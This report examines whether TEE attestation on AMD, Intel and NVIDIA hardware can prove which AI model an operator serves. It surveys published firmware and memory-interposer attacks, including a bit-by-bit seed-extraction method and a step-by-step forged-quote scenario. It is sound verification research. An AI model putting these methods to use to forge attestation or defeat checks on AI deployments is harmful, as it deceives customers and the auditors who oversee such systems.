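| The company made each chip's secret properly and kept no copy | Someone with a copy can sign evidence without the chip |
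| Its certificate authority signs only keys from genuine chips | A program on an ordinary server can pass as a chip |
| Its closed firmware measures software correctly and keeps the host out | Validly signed evidence can describe software that isn't running |
| Its reference values belong to sound firmware | A match approves flawed firmware |
| Its revocation data is complete and up to date | A chip with a leaked key keeps passing |

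Outsiders can test very little of this. Shen and Qin (2026) note in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that AMD publishes nothing about how its server chips protect the root secret behind their attestation keys. They learned how one generation protects the secret by breaking that protection.

### Dishonest, hacked or under orders

A dishonest chip maker could forge attestations without tampering with any chips. It could generate a key pair on an ordinary computer and certify the public key as belonging to a genuine processor. Whoever held the private key could then sign quotes with any launch measurement, including the one for an audited model. A thief who stole the company's certificate-signing key could do the same.

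The company could also sign firmware with a hidden flaw and list its hash among the reference values. This would be riskier than issuing a false certificate, because copies of the firmware would be on customers' machines, where a researcher might find the flaw. An attacker could show a false certificate to a single customer and never use it again.

A government could order a company to do either, and the evidence would look the same. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so this worries foreign governments most. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) calls confidential computing a key technology for Europe's "sovereign cloud" plans, which are partly meant to reduce dependence on foreign providers.

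A customer who suspects an operator of serving a cheaper model has less reason to worry about a dishonest chip maker. The chip maker would have to help the operator cheat, risking its own business to save the operator money. Mistakes by an honest chip maker are a more likely problem.

The server depends on certificates from both manufacturers being genuine, so relying on two companies doesn't spread the risk. A false AMD certificate is enough to fake the evidence about the weights, and a false NVIDIA certificate could make a GPU look protected when the host can write to its memory.

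### What a hostile host can reach on an H100

Gu and colleagues looked for mistakes in NVIDIA's confidential mode by acting as a hostile host. When they scanned the GPU's control registers, about 1,000 reads returned a value with confidential mode on, compared with about 333,000 with it off. A firewall that blocks reads makes the registers hard to study, because a zero can mean either that the firewall blocked the read or that nothing is at that address.

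One of the values still visible shows when the GPU has logged a memory fault. Gu and colleagues called on NVIDIA to explain what the others are for. To change a model's answers, an operator would need to write to a register that affects them. The scan only read the registers, so it doesn't show whether that is possible.

Gu and colleagues also traced six paths by which the CVM and the GPU exchange data through memory that the host can read and write.

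| Path | Protection | What the host can see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Management commands to the GPU | Encrypted contents | Headers and queue positions |
| Memory transfers through the GPU's management processor | Encryption | Timing, which hints at the size of a transfer |
| Reports of memory faults | Encryption | A pointer that moves when a fault occurs |
| Unified memory, which moves data between CPU and GPU automatically | Signed setup commands, encrypted work commands | The setup queue and its completion signals |
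| Erasing freed GPU memory | Signed commands | The commands, and the signals that report completion |
| CUDA, which carries the weights, prompts and GPU programs | Unknown | Unknown |

The most worrying weakness is in the path for management commands. The driver encrypts each command but not the queue's metadata. The host can find the queue by scanning memory for a page whose first entry is its own address. The host can then alter the pointers that mark the next command to read, which might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. Gu and colleagues call this a possible partial loss of integrity.

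These are real but modest leaks. The host can learn which kinds of operation the GPU is doing and when, and a forged completion signal might make the driver treat memory as erased when it still holds someone's data. The results are better for the model's identity, because none of the five paths Gu and colleagues could inspect gave the host an obvious way to substitute weights of its choice.

But the weights travel by the sixth path, through closed-source CUDA, so the verifier still has to trust NVIDIA on the path that matters most for the model's identity. Gu and colleagues tested two driver versions, from the 550 and 570 series, and later ones may behave differently. They reported their findings to NVIDIA, but their paper doesn't include a reply.

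### Tampering with a running CVM

A flaw in the CPU is more serious than these leaks, because the CPU signs the evidence about the weights. According to the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), AMD designed SEV-SNP to withstand a hostile hypervisor, even one that pauses the guest at will and controls its devices. Many of the published attacks require administrator privileges on the host. The operator of an AI service already has those privileges, so this requirement is less reassuring here than it is for a company that trusts its own administrators.

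CacheWarp, an attack from 2023, exploited INVD, an instruction that discards the contents of the CPU's cache. Because the cache holds recent writes that haven't reached main memory, a malicious host could make a CVM lose its latest changes and carry on with older values. In principle, the host could use this to erase the record of a failed check. Unmitigated Risk, a security practitioner's blog, calls CacheWarp the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's integrity protection. AMD fixed it with an update to the CPU's microcode, the built-in code that carries out some of its instructions.

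Researchers at Google then found a flaw in how AMD's CPUs check microcode updates. The check used an insecure hash, so an attacker with administrator privileges could load microcode that AMD had never signed and change how the processor behaves. AMD lists the flaw as CVE-2024-56161 and warns that it could compromise a CVM's confidentiality and integrity. AMD released fixes for most server chips in December 2024 and announced the flaw in February 2025. Some machines also needed new security firmware before their attestation reports could show that the fix was in place.

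In the StackWarp attack, disclosed in January 2026, the host changes an undocumented CPU setting, which can corrupt the stack pointer of a CVM running on the same core. A program uses the stack pointer to find its working data and the place to return to after each function, so an attacker who controls it can redirect the program. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* attributes the problem to missing access controls on the setting, and AMD has released fixes. An operator who took over a server this way could load another model, and the launch measurement would still match.

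An attacker may not need a flaw in the chip. Shen and Qin describe a 2025 attack by Takekoshi and colleagues that uses the ACPI tables, which the host supplies to describe the hardware and which can contain small programs. The launch measurement does not cover these tables, so a malicious host can use them to inject code into the CVM's kernel. One defence is to run the CVM's most sensitive code at a higher privilege level than the kernel.

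### Forging the launch measurement

Two attacks from 2026 go further and forge the attestation report. Both interfere with the AMD Secure Processor, a small processor inside the chip. This processor measures CVMs and signs their reports. At startup, it also fills in a table that records the owner of each page of memory, and SEV-SNP's protection depends on that table.

In Fabricked, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde changed the routing of the chip's internal connections, so that the security processor proceeded as if it had set up the system when it hadn't. They could then read and write a CVM's memory and forge its reports. According to Tom's Hardware, the attack works every time. AMD attributes the flaw to a missing check in the security processor's firmware, which it has since fixed (*SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, 2026). AMD rates the flaw 5.9 out of 10, but the scoring system gives lower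 ratings to attacks that require administrator privileges, so the rating understates the danger from an operator, who already has them.

Mior achieves a similar result in a different way. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the ETH Zurich researchers redirected the security processor's writes to the memory of a graphics card they controlled. They think the security processor reads the values back to check them, and the card could return the right ones. Startup finished without an error, but part of the real table was never filled in. The researchers could then turn on debugging for a CVM configured to forbid it, and read and write its memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts.

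In a second test, they copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one. The processor then signed reports that described the harmless image. An operator could use this to run any model while reporting the launch measurement of an audited one. If the root hash of the weights is on the kernel's command line, it is part of that measurement, so a verifier would find the correct root hash too. Every later check would succeed because the malicious software could supply the expected configuration file and put the customer's nonce in the quote.

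Mior, which the researchers' own page calls a software-only attack (XCA, *Mior*, 2026), requires control of the hypervisor, the BIOS (the firmware that starts the server) and a device such as a graphics card. A remote intruder would struggle to get all three, but an operator who owns a GPU server may already have them. The researchers tested the attack on one chip, an EPYC 9135 from AMD's Zen 5 generation, and consider the previous two generations potentially affected.

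### Stealing the root secret

Firmware updates can repair these flaws only if a machine can't lie about its firmware version. AMD enforces this by deriving a different attestation key for each version. In simplified form, the chip starts with its root seed and hashes it repeatedly:

seed(255) = root seed

seed(*v* − 1) = Hash(seed(*v*))

Firmware with version number *v* gets a key derived from seed(*v*). An attacker who breaks version 20 can compute the seeds for version 19 and below, but would have to reverse the hash to get the seed for version 21. The attacker therefore can't sign as the repaired firmware.

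Shen and Qin defeated this scheme on AMD's EPYC 7003 processors, known as Milan, the first to support SEV-SNP. They loaded old firmware and used a flaw in how the chip decrypts it to run their own code on the security processor. That code couldn't read the fuses that hold the root seed, but it could write to them, and a write can change a 0 to a 1 but never back. This gave Shen and Qin a way to find the seed one bit at a time:

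1. Set one bit of the seed to 1.
2. Restart the server, so that the chip derives its keys again.
3. Compare the new key with the previous one. If it has changed, the bit was 0. If it hasn't, the bit was already 1.

The seed has 256 bits, so this takes 256 restarts, or less than a day at five minutes each. An attacker could then compute the chip's key for any firmware version and sign forged reports without using the chip.

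AMD responded that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls the first stage a "legacy attack" and says that it doesn't work on firmware released since 2021. That answer is good enough for an owner who wants to protect a server but not for a verifier, because a dishonest operator can put the old firmware back, extract the seed and then sign reports that claim to come from the newest version. A verifier who doesn't trust the operator should probably reject all evidence from Milan processors.

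### Intel TDX and attacks on secrecy

The software attacks on Intel TDX that Unmitigated Risk describes mostly threaten secrecy. In TDXRay (2026), researchers reconstructed users' prompts word for word by watching which parts of memory a CVM used as it split the text into tokens. This doesn't let the operator change the model or forge a quote. The difference from AMD's record may partly reflect where researchers have looked, so it doesn't prove that TDX is more secure.

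Attacks that expose secrets can also undermine proof of the model's identity if one of those secrets is a key. In Skyfall, which targets AMD processors, researchers from ETH Zurich and Google recovered a disk-encryption key from a test CVM. They had modified its kernel to pause while the key was in the processor's registers, though they say a real attacker could reach the same point by running the CVM one step at a time. An operator might steal a CVM's connection key in the same way.

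### Patches and the machines that don't have them

A verifier can require a minimum firmware version, which AMD lists in its security bulletins. To address Fabricked, the security firmware must be at least version 0x1D on EPYC 7003 processors, 0x1C on the 8004 and 9004 series, and 0x5 on the 9005 series. An EPYC 7003 machine that reports 0x1A would meet the 0x18 minimum for the microcode signature flaw but could still be vulnerable to Fabricked. Its report would carry a valid signature whether or not the firmware met the minimum, so the verifier has to check the version number as well.

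AMD sends new firmware to the server makers, which build it into their own BIOS updates. The operator then has to install the update and restart the server. A dishonest operator can skip the update, so the fix protects a remote customer only once the verifier rejects older firmware versions.

Until a flaw is disclosed, a verifier has no public reason to reject machines that lack the fix. AMD released fixes for Fabricked for its main server processors between November 26 and December 15, 2025, and published its bulletin on April 14, 2026. For about four months, an unpatched machine could pass a careful check while AMD and the researchers knew how to attack it.

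The Mior attack became public before the fix was fully available. AMD listed new security firmware dated August 12, 2026, and the researchers published in November, but AMD planned to give server makers the matching platform firmware only in December. A verifier that requires the full fix might have to turn away honest operators who are still waiting for their update, but waiving that requirement means accepting machines that a capable operator could have subverted. Verifiers have tended to accept vulnerable machines. Unmitigated Risk notes that in 2022, machines with known flaws in SGX, Intel's older TEE, kept their trusted status for months after disclosure.

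Raising the minimum version excludes every machine with the old firmware at once. It doesn't protect against a stolen root seed, because whoever holds the seed can produce a valid signature for any version. AMD would have to revoke that chip's certificate, which it can do only if it knows the seed was stolen, so an operator who extracted a seed secretly could keep using it.

Newly discovered flaws also weaken old evidence. Suppose an auditor has kept an answer that a CVM signed in October 2025. The signature still verifies, but the server's firmware was vulnerable to Fabricked at the time, so the operator could have forged the evidence behind it. Patching the server now would not rule that out.

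### Open code and outside audits

Chip makers have let outsiders examine some of their code. AMD and Google audited the security processor's firmware before SEV-SNP's release and found several vulnerabilities. AMD then published part of that firmware in 2023. According to Shen and Qin, a researcher named Dohrmann later found more flaws, some caused by typing errors. In February, AMD (2026) disclosed further flaws that its own staff and third parties had found. One was a debug interface that a privileged attacker could switch on, which AMD rated 8.7 out of 10 for severity.

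NVIDIA has published the source code for its attestation tools and the kernel part of its driver, but not for the GPU's firmware or CUDA. In *SoK*, Wang, Huang and colleagues surveyed 51 TEEs for GPUs and other accelerators. They found that only 12 had public source code and that most lacked features needed to make attestation reliable.

Published firmware is most useful if outsiders can rebuild it and match its hash to the one in the evidence. Even then, they would have to trust the chip's circuits and read-only code. Unmitigated Risk suggests using a checking service that is independent of the cloud provider, which would keep the provider from judging its own evidence. But if the service accepts a forged report from a flawed chip, everyone who relies on the service will accept it too.

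## What can an attacker with physical access to the server do?

An attacker with physical access to a server can extract secrets from a CVM's encrypted memory and, on Intel processors, forge quotes. This works even on a fully updated server, because the weakness is in how server processors encrypt memory. Researchers demonstrated it in 2025 with three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail.

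All three use a physical interposer, a device placed between a processor and its memory. Server memory comes on removable modules, and whatever a CVM stores there travels over wires on the motherboard. The processor encrypts the data first, so only ciphertext reaches the interposer.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues spied on the memory bus, the wires between the processor and memory, using a setup they built for less than $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts. Companies that rely on TEEs have often argued that such attacks need a laboratory and expensive equipment. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, used this kind of attack to learn which addresses a protected program used. *TEE.fail* attributes to that work an estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment.

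### Equal data, equal ciphertext

Server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically, which means that the ciphertext *c* depends only on the key *k*, the address *a* and the data *m*:

*c* = E(*k*, *a*, *m*)

The key stays the same while the CVM runs, so a program that writes the same data to the same address twice puts the same ciphertext on the wires both times.

Suppose a program works through a secret number two bits at a time and stores each pair of bits at the same address. Before it starts, it writes 0, 1, 2 and 3 to that address in order, as anyone can learn from its public source code. An attacker with an interposer records the four ciphertexts, shortened here to two characters each:

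| Value written | Ciphertext |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7F |
| 1 | 2C |
| 2 | E1 |
| 3 | 94 |

The program then processes the secret, and the attacker sees 2C, E1, 2C, 7F. These are the ciphertexts for 1, 2, 1 and 0, or 01 10 01 00 in binary, so the attacker knows the secret is 100 in decimal without learning the encryption key. The method works only for data with few possible values, because nobody could record a ciphertext for every possible block of random data.

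Intel's older SGX design for desktop and laptop processors prevented this by adding a value *v* that changed with every write:

*c* = E(*k*, *a*, *v*, *m*)

The second 1 in the example would then have had a different ciphertext from the first. That design also protected against replay, in which an attacker puts an old ciphertext back at the address it came from. Server TEEs have dropped this protection, so an old ciphertext still decrypts correctly and the processor can't detect that it is out of date.

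Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up these protections to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. The weights of Gemma 4 31B alone are more than 100 times the old limit. Tracking every write adds a lot of overhead at this scale. If each 64-byte block needed an 8-byte version number, a terabyte of memory would need 125 gigabytes of version numbers, and the processor would have to protect those from tampering too. According to *TEE Anchor*, performance was one reason Intel discontinued the older design.

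### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| TEEs attacked | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Interposer | Passive: records traffic | Active: redirects traffic | Passive: records traffic |
| Equipment cost | Under $1,000 | About $50 | Under $1,000 |
| What the researchers extracted | An Intel attestation key | Data from protected memory | An Intel key that certifies attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD CVM |

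In the WireTap attack on Intel SGX, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue slowed the server's memory traffic enough to record it with second-hand equipment. They also had to control when the protected program ran. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that they obtained the machine's attestation key within 45 minutes. SGX protects individual programs rather than whole virtual machines, so WireTap had little direct effect on AI services that run in confidential virtual machines (CVMs).

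Battering RAM came from a different team, led by KU Leuven in Belgium. Its interposer makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address that the processor doesn't protect. The team used a similar trick in its 2024 attack, BadRAM, which needed only $10 of equipment according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes, but Shen and Qin note that Battering RAM evades a startup check for duplicate addresses. In KU Leuven's announcement, researcher Jo Van Bulck says the attack requires limited physical access to the server's motherboard.

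TEE.fail extended WireTap to DDR5, the memory in current servers, and to CVMs. Chuang and colleagues tested the attack on Intel's 5th-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 processors. Intel's security announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), also lists the 4th-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6.

The attacker needs control of the server's operating system as well as physical access. The interposer can observe only one of at least 16 memory channels, so the researchers modified the kernel to make the data they wanted pass through that channel. Needing both kinds of access is a serious obstacle for a thief who gets into a data centre for an hour, but an operator who owns the server already has both.

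Estimates of the time needed vary. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, gives about 15 minutes. An operator has time for either, and could probably spend a week on the attack.

### From one signature to any quote

TEE.fail's most important result for attestation depends on how Intel certifies its keys. Intel issues a certificate for each machine's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). A small Intel program uses the PCK to certify the attestation key, which signs the quotes. Both SGX and TDX rely on this program, which keeps the PCK in memory that the processor encrypts deterministically.

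Intel's program signs with a common method called ECDSA. For each signature, it picks a secret number *k* that it never uses again and computes

*s* = (*h* + *r* · *d*) / *k* (mod *n*)

where *d* is the private key and *h* is the hash of the message. The values *r* and *s* form the signature, and *n* is a public constant. Anyone who learns *k* for one signature can rearrange the formula and compute the private key:

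*d* = (*s* · *k* − *h*) / *r* (mod *n*)

The program processes *k* a few bits at a time, much like the one in the example, and looks up each group in a small table. Chuang and colleagues matched the ciphertexts to recover *k* and then the PCK from a single signing operation.

They did this on a machine whose status was "UpToDate", the highest trust level in Intel's attestation system. With the PCK, they certified their own attestation keys and used them to sign arbitrary SGX or TDX evidence. According to the Ethereum post, a TDX quote they forged with nonsensical measurements still verified as UpToDate.

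The attacker needs the interposer only once. After that, an ordinary computer can sign forged quotes that appear to come from the attacked machine, so one compromised server could supply forged evidence for a whole fleet. Intel could revoke the certificate only if it learned of the theft, and the same limit applies to a stolen AMD root seed.

Protecting the PCK alone wouldn't be enough, because an interposer can also extract an application's own keys. Chuang and colleagues showed this on Secret, a blockchain network that runs confidential programs in SGX. They stole a private key from a node's protected memory and used it to get the master key that all the nodes share, without attacking the attestation system. An attacker may be able to steal an AI service's connection key and the key that signs its answers in the same way.

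### The AMD result

On AMD processors, TEE.fail extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran in a CVM, but did not extract the processor's attestation key. The OpenSSL code was designed to hide secrets from attackers who measure its running time. Zen 5 has a feature called Ciphertext Hiding, which AMD added after earlier software attacks to stop the hypervisor from reading a CVM's encrypted memory. It doesn't stop an interposer from reading the ciphertext from the wires.

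The attack on AMD didn't produce a forged attestation report, so it is less damaging than the Intel one, but it still gives a dishonest operator a way to cheat. The operator could run the audited model in a genuine CVM, steal the key that signs its answers, and use that key to sign answers from a cheaper model on another server. The CVM's quote would still be accurate, and the signatures would verify.

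An attacker with a stolen connection key could carry out a similar deception unless the service attests after the TLS handshake. Even then, the operator might be able to extract the secrets of each connection. AMD's attestation keys aren't safe on every processor, since Shen and Qin extracted the root secret of the EPYC 7003 series using only software.

### A GPU report from another computer

Forged CPU quotes also undermine the evidence about the GPU. Chuang and colleagues tested this on Phala's container software, dstack. They took a valid attestation report from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own. They then ran a programming notebook and a front end for a large language model, both of which use dstack, without any TEE protection. Both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation checks.

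The GPU's report was genuine, but only the CPU's quote ties such a report to a particular machine. If an attacker can forge that quote, a genuine GPU report is no longer evidence that the GPU is in the machine doing the work.

TEE.fail defeats NVIDIA's protections only indirectly, although Schneier's post describes it as defeating those of all three chip makers. Chuang and colleagues did not extract a key from a GPU or change its firmware, so NVIDIA couldn't have prevented the result just by fixing its report format. Even a field identifying the CVM wouldn't help much if the attacker could forge that CVM's quote.

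### A forged quote can contain any weight hash

To see how this affects a weight hash, suppose an operator with a stolen PCK advertises Gemma 4 31B on an Intel server but runs a smaller model on an ordinary machine. The server software is public, so the operator can calculate the measurements a customer will expect, write them into a quote and sign it.

| What the customer checks | What the operator supplies |
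|---|---|
| Certificate chain | Intel's genuine certificate for the stolen key |
| Patch level | UpToDate, as on the machine that the key came from |
| Nonce | The customer's own nonce, in a newly signed quote |
| Connection key | The public key of the ordinary server |
| Launch measurement and registers | The values for the published software |
| Configuration file | The published file, with the root hash that begins `0900ca6b` |
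| GPU report | A genuine report from a GPU elsewhere |

Every check succeeds, including the comparison with a root hash that the customer computed from the public weights. No trustworthy code has compared that hash with the weights in use, so the operator doesn't need to find different weights that produce the same hash.

The defences against later changes don't help here either. More frequent checks only produce more forged quotes. If the protocol attests after the handshake, the ordinary server knows the connection's secrets and can derive the value that belongs in the quote. A runtime register would contain whatever history the operator chose. To detect the substitution, the customer would need evidence from outside the quote, such as a statistical test of the answers or proof of where the server is.

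Chuang and colleagues ran a front end for a language model and didn't report passing off one set of weights as another. But they could sign arbitrary TDX reports, and a verifier treats a weight hash like any other value in such a report or in a file that the report covers.

### Memory inside the GPU package

None of these attacks reached the memory inside a GPU. Their interposers fit between a memory module and its slot, but an H100's memory has no slot because it sits in the same package as the processor. There seems to be no published physical attack on this memory when the GPU is in confidential mode. That is some reassurance to developers worried about thieves copying secret weights from the GPU.

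But the weights in that memory are unencrypted, so someone who managed to tap the connections inside the package could read them. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a defence against weight theft, explains that encrypting them would add too much overhead to every memory access.

A dishonest operator doesn't need to attempt this, because a forged quote and a borrowed GPU report let the operator run the cheaper model on a GPU with confidential mode turned off. Even a developer who only wants to keep the weights secret can't rely on the GPU's packaging, because the weights and their decryption key pass through the CVM's memory on the way to the GPU.

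### Changing memory on an up-to-date server

In September 2026, researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google published *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., 2026), an attack on DDR5 memory that uses an interposer to drop selected writes. The old data stays in memory and still decrypts correctly, so the processor keeps using it. The older SGX design prevented this kind of replay.

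The device's parts cost $159. An attacker who controls the hypervisor and BIOS needs only one brief visit to install it and can do everything else through software. The device runs at the memory's full speed, whereas earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. The researchers have published their designs, so another attacker wouldn't have to repeat the development work.

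On Intel TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues used stale data to gain control of the tables that determine which memory a CVM can reach. They then started their own CVM and replaced its launch measurement with a legitimate CVM's measurement. The processor signed a report containing the false measurement. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers consider this the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

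For a customer checking weights, the result is much the same as with TEE.fail. On Intel hardware, the root hash may be in a runtime register that the launch measurement doesn't cover, but the CVM's firmware controls what goes into that register at startup. An attacker who can forge the launch measurement could therefore run malicious firmware that records the expected hashes there.

DDRop differs in that the processor's own key signs the false report, so the attacker has to keep using the compromised machine to produce quotes. But Intel has no leaked key to revoke.

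TDX has an optional mode called cryptographic integrity, which protects memory more strongly. It can detect tampering with data that belongs to a different CVM, because each CVM has its own encryption key. It would block another of the team's results, in which they switched a victim's CVM into debug mode, copied its memory and then restored it without leaving a trace. It doesn't prevent the forged launch measurement, because there the attacker tampers with a CVM they own. The attack also interferes with CVMs on AMD processors, but the researchers demonstrated forged reports only on TDX.

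### Why Intel and AMD won't fix it

Intel and AMD both say their TEEs aren't meant to withstand these attacks. Intel says in its announcement that TEE.fail doesn't change its earlier statement that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because it also considers them out of scope. Intel assigned TEE.fail no CVE number, according to the Ethereum post, so a verifier who follows only the public CVE catalogue could miss it.

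Manufacturers can't repair existing processors because the circuits that encrypt memory are fixed in the chip. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change how these circuits work, so a verifier can't require a repaired version. New processors could bring back the changing value and the replay protection, though they would run somewhat slower and use some memory for this. *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for such hardware as unrealistic as of 2026. Chuang and colleagues expect interposers to remain a practical threat for the foreseeable future.

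The exclusion is reasonable for customers who rent a CVM from a large cloud company and trust it to guard its building. But Chuang and colleagues point out that many applications now use TEEs precisely to avoid having to trust the operator. Proving which model is running is one such application when the operator owns the servers.

Research designs for attested models often adopt the chip makers' assumption. *PAL\*M*, for instance, treats the machine's owner as an adversary who may try to forge quotes, but puts memory interposers and physically swapped GPUs out of scope. Its evidence can therefore be convincing when the adversary controls only the software, but it can't rule out forgery by an owner willing to open the server and spend less than $1,000.

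## Can attestation bind an operator who owns the hardware?

Attestation can bind an operator only if someone else controls physical access to the server. Chip makers designed confidential computing to protect a tenant who rents a machine from a host they don't trust. But when an outsider wants to know which model an AI company is running, the company is the tenant, and it is also the party the outsider doesn't trust. The company may also own the server and employ everyone who can open it. On current Intel servers, someone who controls the host's software and has an interposer, a device inserted between the processor and its memory, can forge quotes, the signed reports used in attestation.

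How easily the operator could cheat depends on who owns what.

| | Rented cloud machine | Operator's server in another firm's building | Operator's own data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the server | The cloud company | The operator | The operator |
| Who runs the hypervisor | Usually the cloud company | The operator | The operator |
| Who can open the case | The cloud company's staff | The operator's technicians and the building's staff | The operator's staff |
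| Who could forge evidence with a physical attack | The cloud company, or the operator with its help | The operator, before delivery or on a repair visit | The operator, at any time |

A rented machine gives an outsider the most assurance, because the company that guards the server has little to gain from the operator's lie. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) argue that a cloud company wouldn't attack its own servers because the damage to its reputation would outweigh any gain. This is reasonable when Google or Microsoft rents servers to another company. It is weaker for a small hosting company that gets most of its revenue from one AI lab, and it fails when the cloud company sells the model itself,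 as Google does with Gemini, because the company guarding the server is then the one whose claims are in doubt.

Keeping the operator's server in another firm's building helps less than it seems to, because the operator buys the server and can extract the keys before delivery. The TEE.fail attack needs the interposer only once, so the operator could remove it before the server arrives, and the building's cameras would record nothing unusual.

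### NVIDIA's tenant-controlled host

NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal in October 2026, according to the Chinese news report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (界面新闻, 2026). The product lets AI labs run their models on dedicated servers in other companies' data centres. "Bare metal" means that the lab gets the whole server and installs its own operating system and hypervisor.

In its documentation, NVIDIA calls this arrangement a tenant-controlled host. The infrastructure owner is outside the trust boundary, but the lab's host software and administrators "remain trusted". This suits a lab that wants to stop a data centre's staff from copying its weights. NVIDIA adds that the labs verify the environment themselves, so the operator is also the verifier.

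An outsider could still check the GPUs' reports, but these don't identify the model, and the lab's administrators can load any weights. If the host software reported a hash of the weights, the outsider would still have to trust the lab, because an administrator could change the software that computes the hash.

NVIDIA's documentation also describes deployments in which the workload runs in a confidential virtual machine (CVM) or a confidential container, isolated from the host's privileged software. A lab that wanted to convince outsiders could use one of these on its own servers. Its administrators could then no longer log in to repair a running model server, a drawback for a company that often changes its software, but they would still have physical access to the hardware.

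### Platform Ownership Endorsements

A quote shows that a chip is genuine but not where it is. Google publishes the firmware that its Intel CVMs use, and *Physical integrity* points out that anyone could start it on a server in a basement. When that post appeared in 2026, the resulting quote would have looked the same as one from Google's data centre.

Proof of cloud is meant to fill this gap. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach's *Mind the Gap* defines it as cryptographic proof that a confidential workload runs on hardware in a known provider's infrastructure. The paper compares two versions, one from Intel and one from Flashbots, which develops software for the Ethereum blockchain.

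Intel's version, Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE), uses a number that is already in Intel's attestation evidence. This number, the Platform Instance Identity (PIID), is 16 or 32 bytes long and belongs to one server. The format comes from Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*. In use, it works like this:

1. The provider installs a server and records its PIID.
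2. The provider signs an endorsement containing the PIID, the owner's name and the dates between which it is valid.
3. A CVM on the server produces a quote, and the hardware includes the PIID automatically.
4. The verifier checks the endorsement's signature and dates, and compares its PIID with the one in the quote. If they match, the verifier learns the owner's name.

Intel doesn't sign these endorsements or decide who may issue them. The verifier has to choose which signers to trust and get their root certificates separately. An AI company with its own data centre could therefore endorse its own servers. The endorsement would be valid and accurate, but a customer who distrusts the company would learn nothing useful from it.

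The draft also specifies that the owner's name should not affect the verification result. The verification software returns the name, and the customer decides whether to accept it. A customer who checks only whether verification succeeded could miss that the operator has vouched for itself.

The signer doesn't have to own the server, so a firm that rents out space in its building could endorse a server that belongs to the operator. But the endorsement's only claim is the name of the company that controls the server. It doesn't include the building's address or how well the building is guarded.

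Checking a POE adds only one signature verification and one comparison, but few providers seem ready to issue endorsements. *Physical integrity* reported that Intel's tools hadn't shipped and that Intel planned to put the endorsement inside the quote in a later version. It predicted that providers would wait for that version instead of building a system twice. Intel has since released the first version of a generator that extracts PIIDs from quotes and certificates, according to *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by the moderator Benny_Intel on Intel's forum. AMD had announced no equivalent when *Physical integrity* appeared.

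### Data Center Execution Assurance

Flashbots' version, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), has two roots of trust. Intel vouches for the CPU, and the cloud company vouches for the same server's TPM, a security chip with extendable registers like Intel's.

When attestation relies on evidence from two chips, an operator can attempt what Rezabek and colleagues call a mix-and-match attack. The operator runs the CVM in its own basement and forwards every request for TPM evidence to a server it rents in Google's data centre. Both signatures are genuine, but they come from different machines.

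DCEA covers ordinary rented CVMs and also bare-metal servers, where the operator controls the hypervisor and could attempt this attack. On a bare-metal server, the CVM communicates with a virtual TPM, a program on the host that depends on the physical one. The procedure is:

1. When the server starts, an Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology records the early startup code in register 17 of the physical TPM. The host's operating system and the virtual TPM program go into register 18.
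2. The physical TPM seals the virtual TPM's signing key to those two registers. The key works only while both have the approved values.
3. The CVM hashes the virtual TPM's public key together with the verifier's nonce and puts the result in its quote.
4. The virtual TPM signs the nonce and its own registers, which record how the CVM started.
5. The verifier checks both signatures, the cloud company's certificate for the physical TPM, the hash of the public key, and whether the two sets of measurements agree.

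The last comparison is possible because both sets cover the CVM's startup. Register 0 of the virtual TPM corresponds to Intel's launch measurement, and groups of later TPM registers correspond to Intel's runtime registers. One Intel register can cover several TPM registers, so the values don't match directly and software has to reconstruct them from the startup log.

To carry out the mix-and-match attack, the operator needs software on the rented server to forward the requests. If that software is part of the host, register 18 changes and the signing key stops working. If it runs in a virtual machine on the server, the virtual TPM's measurements should no longer match those of the CVM in the basement. The TPM's certificate and the hardware identifier in Intel's quote identify the particular server. Comparing measurements doesn't, because two servers with the same software have the same measurements.

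The verifier can also send both challenges at once and set a tight time limit, since forwarding a request takes time. This probably helps only against distant relays. In 500 trials, a physical TPM took about 0.55 seconds on average to produce its evidence, with considerable variation. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a relay 100 kilometres away would add only about one millisecond per round trip.

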